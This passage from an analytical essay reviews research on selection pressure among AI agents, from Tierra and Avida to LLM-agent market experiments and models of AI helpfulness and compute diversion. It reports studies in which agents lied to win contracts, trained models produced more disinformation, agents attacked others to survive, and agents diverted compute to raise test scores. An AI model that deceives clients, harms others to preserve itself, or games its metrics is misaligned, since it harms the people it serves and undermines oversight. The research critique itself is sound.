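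Ray also turned mutation off and let pairs of programs of different sizes compete under rules that favoured small ones. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. Programs of 93 instructions died out after about six million steps when competing with those of 79. The 89-instruction programs, though smaller than the 93-instruction ones, lasted less than one million steps because they needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy themselves.

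Parasites appear within the first few million steps of a typical Tierra run. A single mutation in the ancestor can make the marker for its copying routine match the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45, which leaves out the copying routine. Programs can read and run their neighbours' code but can't write over it. The 45-instruction program therefore reproduces by using a nearby host's copying routine, and it needs 44 per cent less memory than the host.

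The parasite competes with its host for space but doesn't damage it directly. It can't take over completely, because it must find a host within a few hundred instructions of itself. When hosts become rare, most parasites fail to find one, make errors and are removed by the reaper, and the hosts recover. An agent that cheaply repackages the published answers of an expensive agent is in a similar position. It can charge less than the original, but only while somebody pays to run the original.

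Hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite together with certain 79-instruction hosts, the hosts quickly eliminated it. Of the 15 parasite variants with 51 instructions that he tested, only one could get around the resistance. Other hosts captured the parasites' processors. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the host's, so the parasite made copies of the host from then on. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction.

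Parasites can also help more types survive. Ray started a population with 20 sizes of host, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the test with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it fits a familiar pattern in ecology, in which an enemy keeps strong competitors from crowding out the rest.

Programs can also depend on each other in more useful ways. Ray split the ancestor into two programs that could each do only part of the copying, so they could reproduce only together, and they formed a stable partnership. The expensive planner and cheap workers that rebuilt SQLite for Cursor also did well together, though people assembled that team and pay for it.

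Programs in Tierra have no task except reproduction. A program that also solved a useful problem would waste processor time and lose to one that didn't. Today's agents get compute because a person or company wants their work, and the agents don't normally decide how many copies of themselves to run.

### Paid tasks in Avida

In Avida, a later system, programs still copy themselves and mutate, but they also receive energy for carrying out task-like logic operations, and this energy lets them reproduce faster. In 2004, Chow, Wilke and colleagues used Avida to study how many types of program can coexist (*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*).

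The researchers gave a population of 3,000 programs nine resources, one for each of nine logic operations. A program earned less from an operation when others had already used up much of its resource. All nine resources were replenished at the same rate, which the researchers varied over a millionfold range between experiments. They did 25 runs at each rate, each starting with a simple program that could reproduce on a basic energy allowance but couldn't do any of the operations.

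With very little inflow, the operations didn't return enough to justify performing them, and the winning programs kept relying on the basic allowance. At intermediate rates, several species evolved from the single ancestor. Chow and colleagues defined a species by how closely programs were related, and they found at most six at the end of any run. In one run with six species, each used more of at least one resource than any other species did. One specialised in a single resource, while another used five. A species could also grow from a small number of programs when the others were common, which is strong evidence that competition kept the mixture stable.

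At the highest resource inflow, there were fewer species, and one fast-reproducing specialist dominated. The simplest operations supplied enough energy for the entire population, so harder operations only slowed down the programs that did them.

The resources in Avida are more like demand for different kinds of work than like chips. The experiments suggest that agents will specialise when customers want only a limited amount of each kind of work. If simple work is practically unlimited and pays well enough, one fast type of agent that uses little compute may fill the hardware while harder jobs go undone. In a real market, the unmet demand for hard jobs would raise their price until someone ran an agent that could do them. Rewards in Avida can't adjust this way because the researchers fixed them in advance.

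Avida also keeps the population at 3,000, with each new program replacing a randomly chosen one. More efficient programs can therefore make up a larger share of the population but can't increase its size. When AI agents need less compute per copy, both their shares and their total number can change.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

A method DeepMind researchers presented in 2018 is closer to present-day AI because its agents are neural networks that learn. They use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The method, described in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019), links these rewards to population size.

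Each agent belongs to a species, and all members of a species share one neural network, much as copies of today's agents share a model. The agents play on separate "islands", each with its own copy of a game. If a species earns high rewards on an island, more of its members play there in later rounds. This makes the island more crowded, and a strategy that worked for a few agents may stop working.

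A game called Clamity shows why this can help agents learn. Each agent is a young clam that swims until it chooses to settle. A clam that settles immediately gets a modest reward, but the best feeding places are more than ten steps away. An agent that trained alone learned to settle at once, and even one with an added reward for curiosity rarely found the best places. In a crowd, clams that settled too close together got no food, so they learned to swim further and eventually found the best feeding places. Members of the species could then use the better strategy even when they played alone. Training with a fixed crowd of 32 also worked, but less reliably.

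In a second game, plant-eating animals did best by eating only one of two kinds of shrub. Eating one kind gave the other more room to grow, so the two types of specialist helped each other. Leibo and colleagues compared four species of 240 agents with one species of 960. The four species earned more, in total and per agent, because each network could learn one job instead of two. This supports the view that agents with different jobs can share hardware, and suggests that a mixture may sometimes produce more than the best single type.

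The method is less informative about which lineages survive. To avoid using ever more computing power, Leibo and colleagues kept the number of agents constant, a rule they called "conservation of compute". They also fixed the size of each species, so a successful species can crowd onto the best islands but can't take compute from a less successful one. An AI provider has no such rule and can give all of an unpopular model's chips to a popular one.

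## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Researchers have recently begun running contests like those in Tierra and Avida with agents built on language models. A population of such agents can change in two ways. Suppose ten agents write long answers and ten write short ones, and a year later all twenty write short ones. Their owners may have dropped the long-winded agents and copied the others, which is selection among agents. Or each long-winded agent may have rewritten its own instructions after getting evidence that short answers do better, which is adaptation within an agent. The Price equation separates the two, with selection in the covariance term and adaptation in the Δz term. An agent needs some information about what works before it can adapt, but selection can act on agents without that information.

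### A market for arithmetic

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, whose control group illustrated drift earlier, isolates selection unusually well. Each population had 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Every prompt descended from two sentences that described an arithmetic service and explained how to submit a number. Each round, all the agents got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The model's thinking mode was off, so an agent could work through the problem only by writing out the steps.

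An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The remaining rules differed between two markets:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token of output cost 1 unit and wrong answers cost nothing.

Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked the model to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent also received 1,000 units. Each market had ten runs of 25 rounds.

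The agents could not have planned to survive. Nobody told them which market they were in, whether their answers were right or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the instruction for rewriting prompts didn't mention the rules either.

Under these rules, an agent in the token market breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. In the accuracy market, an agent that answers a share *a* of the problems correctly earns an average of 100 − 500 × (1 − *a*) per round, so it breaks even at 80 per cent. The first agents used about 310 tokens and got 37 per cent right, so the average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market and would run out of money in the fifth round.

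After 25 rounds, the populations looked like this:

| | At the start | Accuracy market | Token market | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | about 310 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Original prompts with living descendants | 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 5% | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The last column shows the control group, or neutral condition, in which success did not affect survival. Token use and accuracy both rose there, but neither rise was statistically significant. If the rewriting did tend to make prompts more elaborate, token use in the token market fell despite that tendency, which strengthens the case that selection caused the market's fall in tokens and accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the accuracy market, whose agents were significantly more accurate than the neutral group but did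 not use significantly more tokens, so selection may not explain why their answers grew longer.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single original prompt. This never happened in the neutral condition, although both conditions replaced about two agents a round. Part of the difference comes from the rule that only the five most profitable agents could be parents, which would concentrate the population somewhat in fewer lineages even if profits were pure luck.

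The inherited trait was a prompt written in ordinary English, so the researchers could read it directly. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market.

### Why charging for tokens lowered accuracy

Accuracy fell in the token market, even though no rule rewarded wrong answers, because the prompts that saved tokens also stopped the model from writing out its working. Few people could reliably multiply two five-digit numbers without writing anything down, and the model has a similar difficulty. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so it came from the model and not from either market.

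Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. The potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous varieties had a similar problem. Suppose ten agents each use 400 tokens and get 70 per cent right, while ten others each use 100 tokens and get 10 per cent right. In the token market, the first ten lose 300 units a round and go bankrupt in the fourth. The others break even and supply all the replacements. If the replacements, with their new prompts, are as accurate as their parents, average accuracy falls from 40 to 10 per cent. In the Price equation, the covariance between accuracy and number of descendants is negative, even though accuracy has no effect on an agent's income.

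This is strong evidence that a market can change a trait that nobody pays for. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation researchers already knew, so an observer could have predicted the harm. Other correlations are harder to foresee. In one study they cite, fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways.

### Paying for solved problems

Selection can also improve agents' work when they earn money only by helping to solve a problem. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an economy with many of the same mechanisms. Its agents all use the same fixed model but have different prompts. They pay rent and are removed if their wealth falls below zero, while the system adds altered copies of rich agents.

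The agents work on a problem in turns. At each step, the agents whose prompts fit the situation bid for the right to act, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward for solving the problem goes to the agent that completes the solution. An agent that plans well can profit without completing the solution itself, because the next agent pays to continue from a promising position.

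On a standard set of mathematics problems, agents that could write only about 128 tokens at a time improved from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent that the same model scores working alone without those limits. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average only to 41.8 per cent. The rent was the same for every agent however much it wrote, so it put no special pressure on agents that showed their working.

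The improvement came from rewriting agents as well as selecting them. When an agent went bankrupt, the system used its failures to write a corrected replacement. On a test of financial research, removing this step cut average accuracy from 52.5 to 26.0 per cent, while removing the copying of rich agents cut it to 33.5 per cent, so the rewriting seems to have mattered at least as much as the copying.

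### Cooperation over many generations

An agent's earnings often depend on how others behave. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early study of this, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play the Donor Game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half the agents chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone became richer if everyone gave generously, but each agent did better by keeping its units unless others refused to give to agents that gave little. Donors could see how their partner had last behaved, and a little about that partner's earlier partners.

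After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. The researchers ran this experiment five times with each of three models that their developers have since replaced. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose on average, but only three of the five runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away at least half of its money on average, while in the two failed runs it gave away 44 and 47 per cent. With GPT-4o, final wealth declined in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and its agents became poorer when they could pay to punish one another, because they punished too often.

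This experiment combines selection with deliberate learning, since the agents knew the rules and that the richer half would survive. Newcomers based on Claude were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while those based on GPT-4o were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have risen or fallen even if survival had been random, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. The neutral condition in the arithmetic experiment was designed to measure this kind of change.

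A later study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has larger populations and a problem closer to sharing compute. In its example, many AI assistants use a service with limited capacity. Each can do more for its own user by sending more requests, but if they all do so, everyone waits longer.

The simulation followed 512 users for 2,000 generations. Each user chose one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The model wrote a strategy and turned it into computer code, which then played simple games in which individual and group interests conflicted. Users compared their results with those of a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's model and instruction. The copying rule only moderately favoured better results. A user with the worst possible result copied one with the best possible result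 73 per cent of the time, and a user with the best result copied one with the worst 27 per cent of the time.

When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games, and total earnings ended at 4 to 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, the figure was 57 to 91 per cent. In one of the games, contributors get back less in larger groups, which helps to explain the difference. Each player can keep 1 unit or put it into a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally, so a contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and members of such all-cooperator groups earn enough for others to copy them.

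The simulated users have no loyalty to a model and can switch freely, and the assistants can't talk or build reputations. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Even so, the mechanism matters for shared hardware, because hundreds of users may share one rack without knowing who else is slowing it down. A price or a quota for each user would change the game by making heavy users bear more of the consequences of their use.

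### Training one model to win

In two other studies, competition changes an individual model or agent, but there is no population in which some variants leave more descendants than others. These changes can still affect selection later. If a developer trains one model to sell more, every new copy inherits the result, and customers may then prefer that model to its rivals.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most of them chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The researchers told the models to stay truthful throughout.

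The trained models won more often, and most kinds of harmful content became more common. For the second training method, the results include these:

| Content | Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
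| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

Large relative changes can be small in absolute terms. The first row means about three more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024 products. The third row is a more substantial increase, with about 32 more false posts in a set of the same size. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, false product claims and populist rhetoric still rose on average. Disinformation in election messages didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

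Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive. But one pitch falsely said the product was made of silicone, and the comparisons didn't test how buyers would react to discovering this after delivery. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated information.

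Agents can adapt without training by rewriting their own instructions. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents compete for a contract in one of 50 business scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its real abilities and costs. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them using only what they say in public. Another instance of GPT-4o sees the private profiles and records false claims. A competing agent then reviews the session and rewrites its strategy once.

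Without explicit permission to deceive, the six models tested won between 2 and 10 per cent of contracts before the rewrite and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of sessions in which they told at least one falsehood rose only from between 84 and 94 per cent to between 90 and 98 per cent. The share of speaking turns that contained a falsehood grew more, for example from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. The agents could also have learned to argue better, so the comparison can't show how much of their success came from extra lying, despite the title's claim that deception wins.

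Agents instructed to look for honest strategies also won many contracts, and in one case Gemini won every time. Agents instructed to deceive did better in nine new scenarios, where two models won every contract, while Qwen with honesty guidance won 67 per cent. Honesty guidance worked imperfectly, since by the study's count Gemini and Kimi made more distinct false claims per session with it than with no guidance.

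Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means that once nearly everyone follows a strategy, a rare alternative can't spread. The experiment doesn't test this, because one agent rewrites its own prompt once, with no descendants and no honest newcomers trying to enter a population of deceptive ones. It does show that agents exploit a client who can't verify anything. The client also never meets the same bidder again after a failed project, so a bad reputation doesn't hurt the bidder.

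### A drive to survive, or a familiar story

In other experiments, agents face an explicit threat of death. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Their agents live on a 30 × 30 grid and use 1 unit of energy to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce. Food provides 50 units. An agent can also share energy or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules without telling the agent to survive.

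In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. One agent announced its attack with the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, GPT-4o and most of the other models always complied. When the route crossed poison and the prompt warned the agents that they would soon die, compliance fell to 33 per cent for four of the eight models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. An agent that expects to die on the way also has reason to think it will fail at the task, so refusal here is not clear evidence of self-preservation.

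The agents in this simulation could not have evolved an instinct. They did reproduce, but parents and offspring ran on the same model with the same basic prompt, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Whatever made GPT-4o attack was already in the model or came from how the situation was worded.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, which weakens when the model treats the situation as a game. A simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. The original prompt contained references to dying and killing and a request for agents' "thoughts and feelings", all of which would fit a survival story. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder words made little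 difference, but the rest of the prompt still described life and death.

The experiment also seems to have used only six trials per model, because all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. GPT-4o's attacks would then have fallen from five to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. The researchers conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

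Masumori and Ikegami themselves suggest that models absorb survival reasoning from human writing, which is full of it. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, similarly calls training data a kind of "genetic memory". That study placed 16 agents on a smaller grid and varied how much food each needed per turn. Its title refers to a rule in psychology that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. Trade seemed to follow the same pattern:

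| Food needed per turn | Completed trades | Turns before the game ended | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Total trading peaked at a moderate level of need, but the last column shows that agents at the highest level in the table traded faster than at every level except 5. Their total was low mainly because most of them soon died. Apart from the first level, which was repeated, each row is a single game with one model, so a few lucky encounters could have produced the peak. Agents inherited nothing from one game to the next, so selection again cannot have caused their behaviour.

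A real drive to survive should appear in many settings, including ones that don't resemble stories about survival. Researchers could replace "energy" and "death" with a neutral counter that ends the session at zero, and check whether agents still give up other goals to keep it above zero. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) is a step towards such a test because it links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers can measure inside a model. A model could learn such a trait from its training text, so "drive" and "learned pattern" may describe the same thing at different levels. The distinction matters to the owner of an agent that abandons its task mostly because a learned pattern may disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

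### From small markets to deployed agents

The arithmetic experiment is the best of these studies for judging what competition for compute might do, because it has inherited differences, a cost of running and a control group. However, its population was tiny. A lineage that starts as one agent in 20 has to grow 20-fold to take over, while one that starts as one in a million has to grow a million-fold, which takes about 4.6 times as long at the same growth rate. Chance also has less influence in a large population. But deployed agents can change much faster, because a company can test a new prompt and then give it to all its copies of an agent at once.

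A token charge is only a partial substitute for scarce hardware. Total use in the token market fell by about half, from roughly 6,200 tokens a round to 3,200. In a real market with a fixed number of chips, this would free capacity, and either the rent would fall or owners would run more agents. A lower rent would ease the pressure on agents that show their working. The experiment fixed the price at 1 unit per token and held the number of agents constant, so the pressure did not ease.

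The token market also ran at a loss, even in the final round, when the average agent used 160 tokens to earn 100 units. Each newcomer's 1,000 free units kept the population going, much as an investor might fund agents that lose money. Selection favoured the agents that lost least, which is a weaker pressure than requiring them to earn enough to cover their compute.

The link between tokens and accuracy may also be weaker for ordinary work than for five-digit multiplication, where a language model needs to write out its steps. A coding agent spends some of its tokens repeating failed attempts, and a charge for tokens could reduce that waste without harming the result. Nobody has measured the link in a population of deployed agents under this kind of selection.

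The lack of a buyer probably matters most. Nobody in the token market lost anything by accepting a wrong answer, whereas a customer whose program crashes will usually stop paying. The experiment's averages give a rough idea of how much checking would be enough. The final agents in the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. If tokens still cost 1 unit each, the careful agents do better financially only when a mistake costs its maker more than 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. A buyer who checks every answer could charge that much for each error, but one who checks only one answer in ten would have to charge about 3,370 units for each error found, more than 30 times the payment for an answer. Both kinds of agent would still lose money at 100 units an answer, so buyers who want careful work would also have to pay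 more for it.

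## Whether selection favours agents that serve people

People decide which agents to buy, copy and switch off. Their choices could make useful agents spread and harmful ones disappear, much as breeders have made most dogs gentle. Even Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AI, lists accuracy and low cost among the qualities that help one AI replace another. But customers can judge an agent only by what they notice, and an agent that pleases its customer may still harm other people.

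### Choosing agents that please

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments. Cowen wanted to see a formal model for AI, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics.

He argued that such a model should account for users who recommend and reproduce the AIs they like, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant, since few employers look for ruthless staff. He also wanted the model to include contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results. In theory, an employer can completely solve the incentive problem with a worker who doesn't mind risk, for example by charging a fixed fee and letting the worker keep everything the work earns. A worker who dislikes risk would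 do less under the best available contract, though usually still a fair amount. If AIs stopped doing useful work altogether, people would stop investing in them.

Contracts matter only for agents that want income or compute for themselves, but users' choices already affect which models companies keep. The experiment in which charging for tokens lowered accuracy had no users making such choices, so its result can't be evidence against Cowen's argument.

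How well these choices protect people depends on which failures customers notice. Suppose customers leave an agent after any failure they trace to it. A careful agent fails on 5 per cent of its jobs, and customers trace every failure. A hasty agent fails on 20 per cent, but its failures appear months later, when they are harder to trace. If customers trace half of them, the hasty agent loses 10 per cent of its customers each round, while the careful one loses 5 per cent. If they trace only a fifth, the hasty agent loses 4 per cent and gradually displaces the careful one.

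### When a whole lineage can fail at once

In November 2026, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT published the kind of model Cowen had asked for, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Its central idea is that helping people can work as insurance.

Lo and Zhao define a copy as a fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one standard model. A larger model counts as several copies, so population size measures compute, not the number of agents. Time is divided into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a copy earns enough to pay for m copies in the next one. If it also provides a service to people, such as public-health work, the service uses a share c of its resources, so it can pay for only m(1 − c) copies.

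In each cycle there is also a probability p of a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or the power supply, which removes every copy that nobody restores. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their support. People's restoration capacity, h_H, is the number of new copies that result when they restore one. The lineage's own restoration capacity, h_A, is the number it can produce per copy without them. The average number of copies that each copy leaves is then:

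| | Normal cycle | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Unhelpful copy | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Each lineage inherits a policy under which a certain share of its copies help. For example, let m = 1.1 and c = 0.1, and suppose people restore exactly the helpful copies, one for one, while lineages can't restore themselves. Several lineages start with 1,000 copies each and go through 49 normal cycles and one failure:

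| Share of copies that help | Copies after 50 cycles |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | about 6,500 |
| 20% | about 7,900 |
| 40% | about 5,800 |
| All | about 600 |

The lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the failure wipes it out. The lineage in which every copy helps loses nothing in the failure, but it shrinks by 1 per cent in every normal cycle. A lineage with a mixture does best because it gains some protection against the failure without giving up most of its growth.

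Shared failures are a plausible starting point, since Hadfield and Koh also expect copied agents to make correlated mistakes within and between firms. They point to the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which trading algorithms probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. But a market crash doesn't erase the algorithms involved, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of failures to estimate p from.

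### How much help selection favours

Over many cycles, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth comes to dominate. In the simplest case, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the part of this average that depends on the helpful share f is

p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf)

This is greatest when f = p/c. If people offer restoration but no other reward, the general result is

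favoured helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1, the difference between a helpful copy's chance of human restoration and an unhelpful copy's. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when failures are more common or help is cheaper. The next term subtracts the effect of support that goes to unhelpful copies by mistake, and the last subtracts the effect of the lineage's ability to restore itself.

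With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, failures strike once in 50 cycles on average and helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources:

| Accuracy s | h_A/h_H | Calculation | Favoured helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 − 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 − 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.12 | 0 |

Either of two modest weaknesses therefore removes the incentive to help at these values of p and c. Selection favours no help if people's accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even when lineages depend on people completely. It also favours none once a lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about a fifth of people's, however accurate people are.

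Rewards in normal times have a much larger effect. Suppose people also give the copies they judge helpful a bonus B, measured as a share of a copy's normal yield. If r × B is at least c, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. With an accuracy of 0.9 and c = 0.1, a bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough. This version is closer to Cowen's idea, because customers pay for service all the time, not only after disasters.

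### Benefits that every lineage shares

Healthier and richer people can support more AI, but this benefits a helpful lineage's rivals as much as the lineage itself. Suppose two lineages have 1,000 copies each, and helping people leaves one of them with 10 per cent fewer copies after each cycle than it would otherwise have. Its work also improves the economy enough to raise both lineages' numbers by 5 per cent per cycle. With m = 1.1, the helpful lineage grows to about 1,040 copies in one cycle and the other to 1,155. After ten cycles, the helpful lineage's share has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent. By then, the two lineages together are larger than they would have been without its help, but the helpful one is smaller.

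Selection favours helpful agents only when they receive something that unhelpful agents don't. When s = 0.5, people restore helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, so helping puts a copy at a disadvantage.

People face a similar problem, because checking which copies help takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. Suppose some people judge perfectly and the rest support copies at random. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-restoration, selection would favour any help only if at least 71 per cent of people did the checking. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, which would make change very slow. Customers or governments would respond much faster to the incentive to leave the work to others, but institutions can also solve the problem faster, for example by paying for checks out of taxes.

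### More copies, less support for each

A growing AI population can weaken the incentive to help even if people's accuracy and the technology stay the same. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies in total, each copy's expected support falls as the population grows, while its lineage's ability to restore it doesn't. Let targeting be perfect and h_A/h_H start at 0.05, again with p = 0.02 and c = 0.1:

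| Size of the AI population | h_A/h_H | Favoured helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 0.05 | 15% |
| Twice as large | 0.10 | 10% |
| Four times as large | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Five times as large | 0.25 | 0 |

A copy here means a fixed amount of compute, so running twice as many agents on the same chips doesn't increase the population, but building more chips does. But if people had to inspect every agent separately, running more agents on the same chips would also leave less attention for each one. Some kinds of support don't have to be divided among copies. One software patch can repair every copy that uses the same weights, and Lo and Zhao include this kind of restoration in another version of their model.

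A lineage can also devote resources to its own recovery, for example by keeping backups. If backups protect it using fewer resources than helping people does, selection replaces all of the help with backups. The change is abrupt because both provide the same protection, so a lineage does best by using only the more efficient one.

### Three doubtful assumptions

The mixture of helpful and unhelpful copies depends on copies acting independently. Copies that share a model and a prompt often behave alike, though their owners may give them different tasks. If all copies in a lineage make the same choice in each cycle, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. At p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, complete helpfulness then requires about 99.4 per cent accuracy if lineages can't restore themselves. With perfect accuracy, it disappears once the lineages' own capacity exceeds 0.6 per cent of people's,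 instead of 20 per cent.

The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same long enough for selection to work. Lo and Zhao simulated populations that strict human control had made mostly helpful, then removed that control. The helpful share averaged at least 87 per cent over the next 50 cycles, although selection favoured shares of only 20 to 48 per cent. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach those levels. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and nobody can expect p, c or the technology to stay constant for so long. The favoured share is therefore more useful for showing the direction of selection than for predicting how future agents will behave.

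The third assumption affects whether people survive. In the model, helpful copies raise human population growth, and every other copy lowers it. If a helpful copy does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence has no upper limit, at least half of all copies must help for people to survive as AI becomes ever more abundant. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameter values and found that selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them. But such widespread harm is a poor description of ordinary business. A coding agent whose owner spends all its revenue on more copies would count as unhelpful, even if its customers were delighted with its work.

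If instead only one unhelpful copy in ten does harm and the other nine have no effect, the required share falls from 50 to about 9 per cent, and a favoured share of 20 per cent would be enough. The 2.4 per cent figure also depends on the chosen ranges, which Lo and Zhao describe as illustrative, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. More favourable ranges for the frequency of failures, the resources needed to help, people's accuracy and the required share raise it to 99.7 per cent.

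### Prices as a restraint

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers whether market prices can restrain agents whose goals differ from their owners'. The model has no selection, because every firm has the same kind of agent and the agents' goals never change. Each agent divides its firm's compute between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as raising a test score without solving the problem behind the test. It values both the firm's profit and the score. The owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the compute.

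If all agents divert more compute, less is left for useful work. Firms then want fewer workers to work with it, and wages fall. Cheaper labour raises the profit on each remaining unit of useful compute, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. In a numerical example, diverting half of all compute would cut output by 13 per cent but make an extra unit of useful compute worth 74 per cent more.

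Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, for instance because a fault spreads through systems that many firms share. Such a loss destroys profits but does not affect the agents' scores, so expecting one makes useful work less attractive. The same economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In Pinter's example, agents may divert about 3 per cent of compute, which gives a 14 per cent chance of a common loss, or about 87 per cent, which gives a 99 per cent chance. Small changes in expectations would move the economy away from a third equilibrium, at 35 per cent. The example assumes that a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, which makes the danger unusually large.

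To get more plausible values, Pinter asked four language models for three assessments each. The central values in each of the 12 assessments gave a single equilibrium, with between 1.01 and 6.63 per cent of compute diverted. This is weak evidence that diversion is low in practice, because the language models' answers were already based on low diversion. The calculation's only new result was that the risk of a common loss would barely increase diversion.

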